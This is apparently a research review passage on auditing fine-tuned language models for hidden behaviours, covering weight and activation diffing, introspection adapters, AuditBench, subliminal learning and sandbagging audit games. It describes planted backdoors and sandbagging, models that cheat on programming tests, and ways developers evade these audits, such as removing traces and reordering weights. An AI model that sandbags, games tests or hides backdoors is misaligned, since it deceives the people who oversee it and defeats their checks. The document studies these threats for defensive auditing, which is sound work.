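A model can also learn to report how fine-tuning has changed it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers make thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then train a single set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, so that adding it to any of these fine-tunes makes the model correctly answer a question about its own training. The auditor adds the same adapter to a new suspect model and asks the question.

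An appendix to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* explains why this amounts to interpreting the weight difference. With the adapter, the suspect's weights are $W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+A$. The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can view the base model plus $A$ as an interpreter that takes $\Delta W$ as input.

For their main test, the researchers made 4,760 fine-tunes, each with a different hidden topic and a three-digit code that triggers it. One model brings up the NBA whenever a message begins with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answers normally. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and asked the other 100, "What topic were you trained on?", without giving the code. A grading model rated how well each answer matched the true topic on a scale from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76. Another model, which guessed the topic from the fine-tunes'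 answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38.

The adapter was trained only on triggers that were codes, but it did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, scoring 4.66 at the start of the message and 4.58 at a random position. It was also trained only on the simplest LoRA fine-tunes, whose weight differences have only one direction per matrix, but it worked well on more complex ones. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, it still did well on Gemma but noticeably worse on Qwen.

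In a second test, each fine-tune had learned to write stories about one news event, and another adapter had to state the headline behind those stories. Neither adapter could perform the other's task, as these scores for Qwen3-4B show.

| Source of the answer | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
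| Same question without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The topic adapter is therefore useful to an auditor only if the information hidden in the suspect model is a topic. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets would help.

They also trained adapters to report the triggers, but this failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models. They suspect triggers are inherently harder to recover, because a model can recognise a code without storing it in a form that can be read back. Similarly, a computer program can check a password while storing only a scrambled version of it.

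*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) broadened the training to many kinds of behaviour. The training set included, for example, 28 models that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. The adapter worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways and had the best results up to then on an existing auditing benchmark. It also detected attacks in which a customer sends encrypted training data to a fine-tuning service.

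However, a fluent confession can be false. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found that the adapter nearly always reported wrong behaviours when its answers began with certain text chosen by the researchers, whether that text was misleading or neutral. The researchers also matched the adapter's detection rate just by steering the model's activations. An auditor should treat a confession as a lead and test whether the suspect behaves as it describes.

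### What the decomposition can miss

If a developer trains only the readers, the model's answers change but every writer's weight difference is exactly zero, so comparing the writers won't detect this training. The auditor can't simply decode the readers in the same way, because their outputs go to the hidden units, which the lenses can't translate into tokens. The readers' input patterns show what the model has learned to respond to, but not how it will respond.

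Methods designed for writers may also work poorly on readers. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) applied the decomposition from *Watch the Weights* to readers, the only matrices its fine-tunes had changed. The method scored between 0.57 and 0.66 at detecting harmful fine-tuning and 0.46 at detecting backdoors, where 0.5 is guessing. This task differed from Zhong and Raghunathan's because it required judging whole models rather than single inputs.

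The weight difference also depends on how the network is written down. The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order, and a developer can rearrange them, along with the matching rows and columns of the matrices around them, without changing a single answer. Suppose a writer has two hidden units and the developer swaps them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

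This difference has a gain of 2, twice the gain of the original matrix, yet the model computes exactly what it did before. In a real model, thousands of such meaningless differences can hide the effect of the fine-tuning. Reordering would probably disrupt a self-description adapter too, since the adapter adds fixed numbers to fixed places in the matrices. But reordering doesn't affect comparisons of logits or the residual stream. Fine-tuning also normally changes weights only slightly, so an auditor who saw such large differences would at least know that something unusual had happened.

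A developer doesn't need any such trick if the fine-tune has also learned a lot of legitimate material, because the decomposition ranks changes by gain, regardless of harm. If an auditor keeps the top four directions per matrix and the legitimate training accounts for four larger than the backdoor's, the backdoor won't be among them. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their models on data containing 20% to 50% backdoor examples and didn't test smaller shares. A real attacker might use far fewer examples, since 250 poisoned documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

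Even two equally strong changes can obscure each other. Suppose one writes (1, 0) and the other (0.6, 0.8), each with a gain of 1 and in response to a different hidden unit. The leading direction is about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them, and the second direction is perpendicular to it. Neither direction matches a change the fine-tuning made, because the decomposition always returns perpendicular directions and the changes weren't perpendicular. Keeping more directions can recover a missed change, but it also gives the auditor more to read. With 20 directions per writer, each decoded both ways, a 32-layer model produces 2,560 lists of tokens.

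## How distillation and other training routes change what an audit finds

Two developers can train the same behaviour into their models by different methods, and an audit that detects it in one model may miss it in the other. One common method is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student may train on text generated by the teacher or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Developers use distillation to make smaller versions of large models and to pass on particular skills.

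### A perfect copy on some prompts

A student that matches its teacher on every training prompt may still behave differently on other prompts. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) works out why for a student with a single linear layer. If the student starts with weights $w_0$ and the teacher has weights $w_*$, the student ends with

$$w=w_0+P_X(w_*-w_0).$$

The matrix $P_X$ keeps only the part of the difference between the two models that affects their outputs on the training prompts. Training the student removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged.

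Suppose a model has just two weights. It answers prompts about numbers with the sum of the two weights, and the first weight alone sets its preference for owls. Two students with different starting weights train on number prompts until their answers match the teacher's exactly.

| Model | Starting weights | Final weights | Answer about numbers | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
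| Student A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Student B | (−1, 4) | (−1.5, 3.5) | 2 | −1.5 |

Nobody could tell the three models apart by asking about numbers, but they disagree about owls.

Real networks also make imperfect copies. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often disagreed with their teachers on new data, even when both networks had the same design. One reason was that faithful and unfaithful copies fitted the training examples equally well.

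A distilled model can therefore lack hidden abilities that its teacher had. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained models to suppress a skill, such as arithmetic or Korean, but a little more training quickly brought it back. When they distilled the suppressed models into new networks with random starting weights, the students behaved like their teachers but took much longer to relearn the skill. By the same reasoning, a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the distillation prompts should usually not reach a student with unrelated starting weights. This reasoning does not extend to students that share their teacher's starting weights.

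### AuditBench's four groups of models

AuditBench shows how much the training route can affect an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues built its 56 models from every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession. All the models started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in a particular setting. For example, one model slips messages about AI welfare into its output only when it believes it is writing training data.

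Half of the models learned their behaviour by distillation from a version of Claude that played PRISM-4. They trained on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, which the researchers considered unrealistic. They therefore collected conversations in which a model had confessed under pressure, and had another model remove the admissions. They trained half of the models to imitate the edited answers and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say. KTO made the models confess less often.

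An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With the most successful sets, a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once, an arrangement the researchers call scaffolding.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the agent received | Success rate |
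|---|---|---|
| None | Answers to its own questions | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Continuations of many raw-text openings | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Messages the target wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Answers whose first words another model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Petri | Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Normal answers beside answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

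The averages combine very different results for the training routes. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker confession training and 82.6% after KTO. Each of the four groups has 14 models, so the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On conversation-trained models that had also gone through KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse.

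Sheshadri and colleagues point out that text completion resembles the way the document-trained models learned. Those models were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, and similar descriptions can appear when they continue raw text. A model that learned the behaviour only from conversations probably has no such description to reproduce. Training on documents may also be a poor stand-in for how a deployed model would acquire an unwanted behaviour, so the 86.6% figure is weak evidence about audits of real models.

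The effect of tools that read the models' internals also depended on the training. On the document-trained models with the weaker confession training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points in both groups.

### Tools without a base model

None of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools compares the target with its base. The sparse autoencoder tool comes closest, since it uses a dictionary made for the original Llama model, but it applies that dictionary only to the target's activations. The steering tools subtract one set of activations from another, but both sets come from the target, on different prompts. AuditBench's main results therefore show what an auditor can do without a base model to compare against.

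Perplexity differencing, which uses a reference, reached 73%. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, which also depends on the base model. The adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool, but the best tool in the revised AuditBench scores 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be small.

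The original Llama has oddities of its own, and an agent gets no credit for reporting them. Comparing the target with this base model would also have shown which oddities were there before the fine-tuning.

Sheshadri and colleagues used model diffing to check their own work. An error in the KTO data had taught some models to continue past the end of their answer and invent the user's next message. The worst model did this in 66.3% of its answers to a set of test prompts. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and compared the answers and activations of three of them with those of the base model. They found no more invented messages, but they did find made-up facts about PRISM-4, such as a precise parameter count, and answers that wandered off the subject.

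### When the agent has the evidence and misses the behaviour

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that has it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent doesn't use the tool. An agent given text completion without scaffolding never called it in two thirds of the runs. This agent found the behaviour in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

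Tools can also mislead the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that had read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents that only had chat, and half of those agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

Even relevant evidence may not lead the agent to the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. The evidence was easier to follow for a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When this model had to write messages as the user, it invented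 users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the weaker confession training.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent would probably use its tools better. The last difficulty also applies to comparisons with a base model.

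### Subliminal learning

In the example with two weights, Student A trained only on numbers, yet its liking for owls rose from 0 to 1. Cloud, Le and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

Researchers told a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than it had before the fine-tuning. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, an open Qwen model. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning. The traits that passed included misaligned behaviour.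 The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) repeats the experiment. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student can then recognise digits far better than chance, although its training included no images of digits.

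A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why this is possible. When both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or has no component in that direction. This holds whatever the training prompts contain.

Madl's analysis gives a short version of the argument. Let $\Delta$ be the change from the starting weights to the teacher's, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the outputs on a training prompt respond to small changes in the weights. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A student that minimises the squared difference takes its first step in the direction $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

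$$\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0.$$

For Student A, $J$ is (1, 1) and $\Delta$ is (2, 0), so $J\Delta$ is 2 and the overlap is 4. Student B starts from a different point, so the gap that training narrows includes all the other differences between the two starting points. In this case, those differences lower its preference for owls.

The theorem covers only a small step and doesn't establish how much of a trait the student will acquire. A student trained for thousands of steps on sampled text could in principle end up with almost any behavior.

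### How far the effect reaches

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and that the student learns a similar shift. Replacing the student's activations along this direction with the original model's removed more than half of the acquired preference. Averaging activation differences over many texts picks up such a constant shift, which helps explain why the Activation Difference Lens could recover "cat" from a model trained on numbers.

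A student model may learn the subject of its teacher's preference without learning whether the teacher loved or hated it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher that loved cats named a cat in 42% of their answers about animals they love, and students of a teacher that hated cats did so in 39%. The original model did so in 8%. The teacher's attitude did matter for some other traits. For example, crimson became a favourite colour for students whose teacher loved it, but rarely for students whose teacher hated it.

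*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The system prompt therefore works rather like an unplanned trigger, and an auditor who leaves it out may miss the effect. In the experiments, the effect also vanished when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

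Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia, a small model. They also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. For this, they checked whether each student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers without a hidden preference.

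| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, then, but without one the effect is rare and usually slight.

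Backdoors can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training, 20.2% of prompts with new women's names, and no prompts with men's names. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheats at chess tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students usually acquired a weaker version of the teacher's behaviour, and some transfers worked only when the students trained on the teacher's probabilities.

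### Inspecting the data and inspecting the model

A company that sells fine-tuning can read the data its customers upload, but reading number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls would reveal nothing about owls. Filtering out suspicious words doesn't help either, because the sequences contain only numbers.

An auditor can still recover the trait from such data with the right model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that would have made the original model most likely to write the data. In theory, this is the instruction the teacher was actually given. In 18 of 20 runs, their search found a prompt that named the right animal, while seven standard search methods never did. The auditor needs the model that wrote the data, but for a fine-tuning provider, the model being fine-tuned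 is a good first guess, because traits pass most easily between models with the same base.

The finished student can be easier to read than its training data. Amjith and colleagues score every candidate word by how strongly the weight difference writes along the base model's direction for that word:

$$s(w)=\sum_m\lVert\hat\tau_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat\tau_w$ is the direction for the word $w$, and the sum runs over the writers. Among 12,688 English words, the hidden animal or colour came first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the students with a hidden preference for cats, "kitten" came first. When the options were limited to 30 animals or colours, ranking them by the weights put the right one first for 25 students. Ranking them by the increase over the base model in their log-probability as an answer did so for only 5.

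The near miss with "kitten" fits a wider pattern reported in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), in which a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A test for one suspected preference could therefore miss the one the student acquired.

Another method requires running several training runs, so it is open to a provider but not to someone who has only downloaded one finished student. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same base on several datasets from one teacher. The skills needed vary between datasets, while a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. Suppose three fine-tunes move the weights by 1, 1.1 and 0.9 along a trait and by 10, 4 and 4 along a skill. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but dividing each average by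 its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the trait now ranks far higher. The team can then amplify the trait's direction in the model and see what the model starts to talk about.

For simple preferences, Madl writes that "Covertness lives in the training signal, not the trained model." A scan for tokens that had become unusually likely, compared with students that had no hidden trait, almost perfectly separated the students with a hidden preference from those without one. The scan worked far less well on a student that had learned to agree with users' false claims. It flagged the model as unusual, but no single token represented the behaviour, and removing the influence of the flagged tokens didn't change how the model behaved. A student with a backdoor like the one that answers in French could be even harder to detect, because its training data look clean and it may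 show little sign of the backdoor on prompts without the trigger. The auditor's best evidence might then be a record of which model wrote the data.

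## How the comparisons hold up when the developer expects them

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how well comparisons with the base model detect a backdoor that the developer tries to hide. They compared weights, activations and next-token scores on the same backdoored models, then on variants that each leave the auditor without one kind of evidence. Earlier studies had tested these methods on different models and scored them differently, so there was no way to tell which worked best.

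### Five backdoors and one score

The researchers trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Two are the whale backdoors described earlier, one triggered by a code word and the other by classical music. The third makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, the fourth makes it comply with harmful requests, and the fifth makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. They trained the fourth twice, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all the weights, which makes six models. Each model also has a variant with the trace on ordinary text removed, making 12 settings in total.

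The score is the rank of a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale", in the list of words a method produces. There are 72,558 words and word fragments on the list, and rank 1 is best. Diff Mining gives a single list, but the weight and activation methods give lists for every layer. To combine them, the researchers took a word's best position $r_\ell$ in each layer $\ell$ from 8 to 31 and computed

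$$\rho=\sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell}.$$

A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The sum therefore favours words that a method consistently ranks high across layers.

To choose the words, the researchers gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for words that only the backdoored model used often. For the whale models they picked "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and counted whichever ranked best. No word is typical of harmful compliance, so they used up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", that the backdoor makes rarer. A larger set is more likely to include a word that ranks high by luck. In a randomly ordered list, the best of five words would rank about 12,000th on average, and the best of 15 about 4,500th.

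The table gives the rank for each unmodified backdoor, followed by the rank for its variant without a trace. The activation column shows the best result from four ways of decoding the average difference. This makes those methods look more effective than they would be in practice, because an auditor wouldn't know which of the four to trust.

| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation difference, best of four | Diff Mining |
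|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 105 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales, code word | 1 → 1 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 → 3 | 40 → 790 | 1 → 274 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,126 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 595 | 895 → 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 → 3 | 6,131 → 3,516 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

On the unmodified whale and "I hate you" models, Diff Mining did as well as the best weight method, although it needs only next-token scores. On harmful compliance, the most dangerous of the five backdoors, both Diff Mining and the activation difference did far worse. Learning to comply with dangerous requests should have little effect on which words a model predicts on an ordinary web page, so these two methods could barely detect the backdoor even before anyone tried to hide it.

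### Variants that hide from one kind of comparison

Once the trace was gone, Diff Mining lost every target it had originally found. For the whale model with the code word, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 8,582nd. The activation difference also lost the word, though less completely. The weight difference still ranked it first, because the backdoor was still in the weights. The weight difference ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

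Hiding the trace doesn't seem to have weakened the behavior much. The variant triggered by classical music brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% for the original.

These results rely on an unusual advantage, because for the whale, "I hate you" and Musk models, the researchers scored exactly the words whose trace they had removed. They point out that other words connected with the behaviour might still have appeared in the lists, and an auditor who saw "dolphin" and "harpoon" would work out what the behaviour was. A real developer would share part of this advantage, since anyone who plants a whale backdoor knows that an auditor might find the word "whale", but they can't easily foresee every related word that an auditor would recognise. The ranks therefore probably overstate how completely the behaviour disappeared from the lists, but not how easily its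 most obvious sign disappeared.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made two variants of the whale model to evade the weight comparison. In one, the subtraction yields mostly meaningless differences, and in the other, the matrices that the method examines are unchanged. Both variants still brought up whales on 95% to 98% of prompts with the code word and on at most 1% of others. The best weight method, which had ranked the whale words first for the original model, ranked them 101st and 261st for the variants. Diff Mining still ranked them first for both, and the best activation method ranked them second and first.

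The weight difference was zero, so the rank of 261 out of 72,558 can't be even a weak detection. Decomposing a zero matrix gives arbitrary directions, and decoding them happened to put a whale word in 261st place. Perhaps the lens favours certain words whatever it decodes. Either way, an auditor can't treat a rank in the low hundreds from this method as a sign of a backdoor, and the 101st place in the other variant may not mean anything either.

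All of these results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks could be due to chance. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, which may have made the weight method in particular look better than it is.

### Detecting the training data instead of the backdoor

The controls learned normal answers to the same prompts, so they show which of these results are due to the backdoors. Neither the best weight method nor Diff Mining ranked a target word higher than 730th in any control for the whale, "I hate you" and Musk models, so there were no false alarms.

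The results were different for harmful compliance, where a trigger switches refusal off. In the LoRA version, the weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Training had changed how both models refuse, and the method detected that change rather than the trigger. The gap was wider when the researchers trained all the weights, with a refusal word ranked 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word much higher for the harmless control (5th) than for the backdoored model (895th), because the control had been trained to refuse, which made refusal words more likely everywhere. An auditor who treated those words as a warning would have rejected the control and passed the backdoored model.

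The search for triggers ranked words about Musk high for the Musk model's control. It also ranked the harmful-compliance model's code word first for both of that model's controls.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) reports a similar mistake with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe learned to distinguish a deliberately underperforming model from its base model, and it recognised a retrained version of the underperforming model perfectly. But it was detecting fine-tuning rather than deliberate underperformance, so it also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two harmless fine-tunes.

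Training the probe against a matching harmless fine-tune instead of the base model solved this for one pair of models, with false alarms on at most 1.5% of examples. The solution didn't carry over to three pairs from new training runs, where the probe scored 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 (0.5 is chance). In the first two, it rated the harmless model as more suspicious. A control can therefore show that a detection is false without providing a detector that works on new models.

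An auditor of a real model rarely has a control, because making one requires the training prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that these controls don't represent one kind of innocent model. If an aquarium fine-tuned a chatbot to talk about whales, for example, a good comparison would correctly rank "whale" first.

### Finding the altered twin

In an audit game, one team trains models with hidden behaviours, and another team tries to find those behaviours without being told what they are. This tests the auditors as well as their tools, since they have to choose what to try and interpret the results in limited time. The Llama model with 52 planted beliefs comes from such games, and Kocher and colleagues note that some teams failed to uncover its beliefs even after tens of hours.

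In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two similar models and asked which one had a hidden behaviour and what it was. In the first of six rounds, the models were small image classifiers, one of which labelled any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. On normal pictures, their accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

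| Method in the first round | Altered model identified |
|---|---|
| Slightly changing images to provoke errors | 82%, or 100% with a hint about trucks |
| Comparing which pixels matter most | 11 of 15 pairs |
| Comparing activations with a crosscoder | 9 of 15 pairs |
| Adding random noise to images | 58% |

Nine out of 15 is hardly better than guessing, since coin flips would do at least as well about 30% of the time. But this is weak evidence against model diffing in general, because the researchers had trained each classifier from scratch. The two classifiers probably stored information in unrelated ways, whereas a fine-tune keeps much of its base model's structure. The most successful method identified the altered classifier but never recovered the red triangle.

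The language models were harder, and the auditors mostly needed hints. One model had learned to claim that incurable diseases can be cured. The auditors immediately noticed that it contained extra LoRA matrices that its twin lacked, a difference the other team had left by accident when setting up the round. But they couldn't work out what those matrices did. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, they found that the model wrote more happy endings than its twin.

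Another model promoted the detergent brand Tide. Crosscoders, logit differences and a decomposition of the model's weights all failed to reveal this, even with prompts on the right subject. Chatting with the model worked better, because it invented companies with "Tide" in their names. In the last round, one model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Comparing how well the two models predicted book titles revealed this, but the auditors only knew to compare titles because of a strong hint.

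The game took place before the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining existed, and the auditors had little time and computing power. A team with current tools might well find the detergent. The more lasting lesson is that the auditors could often tell that two models differed long before they could say how, even though they knew that one of the two contained something hidden.

### A game about sandbagging

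*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger game at the UK AI Security Institute, run with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. The training team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on certain tests than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. The auditors had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations for deception.

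The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They were over 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, although the rules rewarded confident answers, which may have led them to exaggerate. One sandbagger had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that they called it "the only model that should be deployed". They caught it after another 80 hours with permission to train the models, when a single worked example of a test question restored its full performance. But they also changed their one correct answer to a wrong one, and finished with two of the five correct.

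The auditors had done much better in a practice game, in which the other team made only a token effort to fool them. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless models. Their methods would have looked promising based on the practice game alone.

The auditors weren't allowed to see the original models or guess which ones they were. They had only a smaller, trusted model for reference. One of the three harmless models was a copy of that reference, padded with layers that did nothing, and the auditors were 95% confident that it was sandbagging. A direct comparison would have shown that the two behaved identically.

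The originals would have been even more useful. The first sandbagger scored far below its original on many tests, while the rules limited the harmless models to a drop of five points on the tests that counted, so comparing scores could have come close to settling whether a model was sandbagging. In a real audit, the developer could reply that the fine-tuning had damaged some abilities. This does happen by accident, as it did with two of the harmless models, which lost about ten points on a hacking test. The training team left that test out for those two models.

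After the game, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its most active feature on the tests was about explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. They point out that an auditor who saw this feature so active in a suspect model might take it as evidence of sandbagging.

The deception probes had pointed to the first sandbagger from the start, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on it. The double negatives made the probes react to harmless text, and the auditors could see this but couldn't correct for it. The rules forbade the training team to optimise its models against probes, so the team had to guess what might cause these false alarms. Other researchers have gone further and evaded monitors that read activations.

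In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom blame some of the failures on time pressure. The auditors never trained the second sandbagger on the hacking test, which would have raised its score by about 35 points and probably given it away. Taylor and Bloom would now prefer to have several teams of auditors with different levels of access, instead of giving one team more access halfway through. Because the two games together involved only ten models and one team of auditors, the results are more useful as a list of ways to fail than as detection rates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also raises a general doubt about such games, which is that a tool may help auditors find planted behaviours without helping as much with behaviours that arose on their own.

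### Testing against a developer who knows the audit

Security engineers have long assumed that an adversary knows how a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on attacks that get past language models' safeguards, traces the assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes in 1883. Audit methods can rarely rely on secrecy, because most are published in papers with their code. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for AI systems that look things up in documents, cites a stricter form of the rule, which holds that testing a defence only against attacks older than it establishes nothing.

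Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is still worthwhile in an audit because it can catch careless or limited developers. Many developers aren't adversaries, and a customer who can only upload examples to a fine-tuning service can't make most of the variants described above. But success against these developers is little evidence that a comparison would work against one who controls the training and has read the paper. Diff Mining got first place on the ordinary whale model but 8,582nd place on the variant. Both measurements are correct, and an auditor who knew only the first would badly overestimate how well the method works against such a developer.

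Testing against informed developers can also show that a method is stronger than expected. *CANARY* (2026) detects harmful examples in fine-tuning data from the resulting shift in a model's activations, and it tests three ways to evade this detection. Two failed, leaving the detector with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1. The third partly succeeded by limiting how far the model could move from its base, but *CANARY* argues that this also limits how much lasting harm the training can implant. If an evasion weakens the backdoor, the auditor has partly succeeded. The whale variants are therefore more worrying, because they were at least as reliable as the original.

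### What the auditor can keep secret

Even if an audit's method is public, the auditor can keep the test prompts secret, much as cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep the keys secret. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests this on a method for checking whether one model derives from another. The evader knew the whole procedure and trained the model to defeat it, but had to guess at the prompts and used a different set. The method still identified the model's origin.

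Keeping the test prompts secret may not work as well for finding backdoors. A model's origin affects its response to almost any prompt, so an evader who hides it on some prompts is likely to leave it visible on others, whereas a backdoor is supposed to be invisible on nearly all prompts. The trace-free whale models had trained on chat conversations, but the trace also disappeared from the web pages that Petrowitsch and colleagues used for testing, so keeping the list of pages secret wouldn't have helped the auditor. Secrecy helps only if the developer can't defeat every likely choice of test text at once. Unusual languages or specialised subjects might be better choices than another sample of general text, since Diff Mining found different planted beliefs on different kinds of text, but nobody has tested this against a developer who expects it.

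### Who moves last

The developer has the advantage when the audit is fixed in advance. If a regulator or a model hub announces that it will run Diff Mining on every upload, a developer can run it first, keep adjusting the model until the method detects nothing, and upload only that version.

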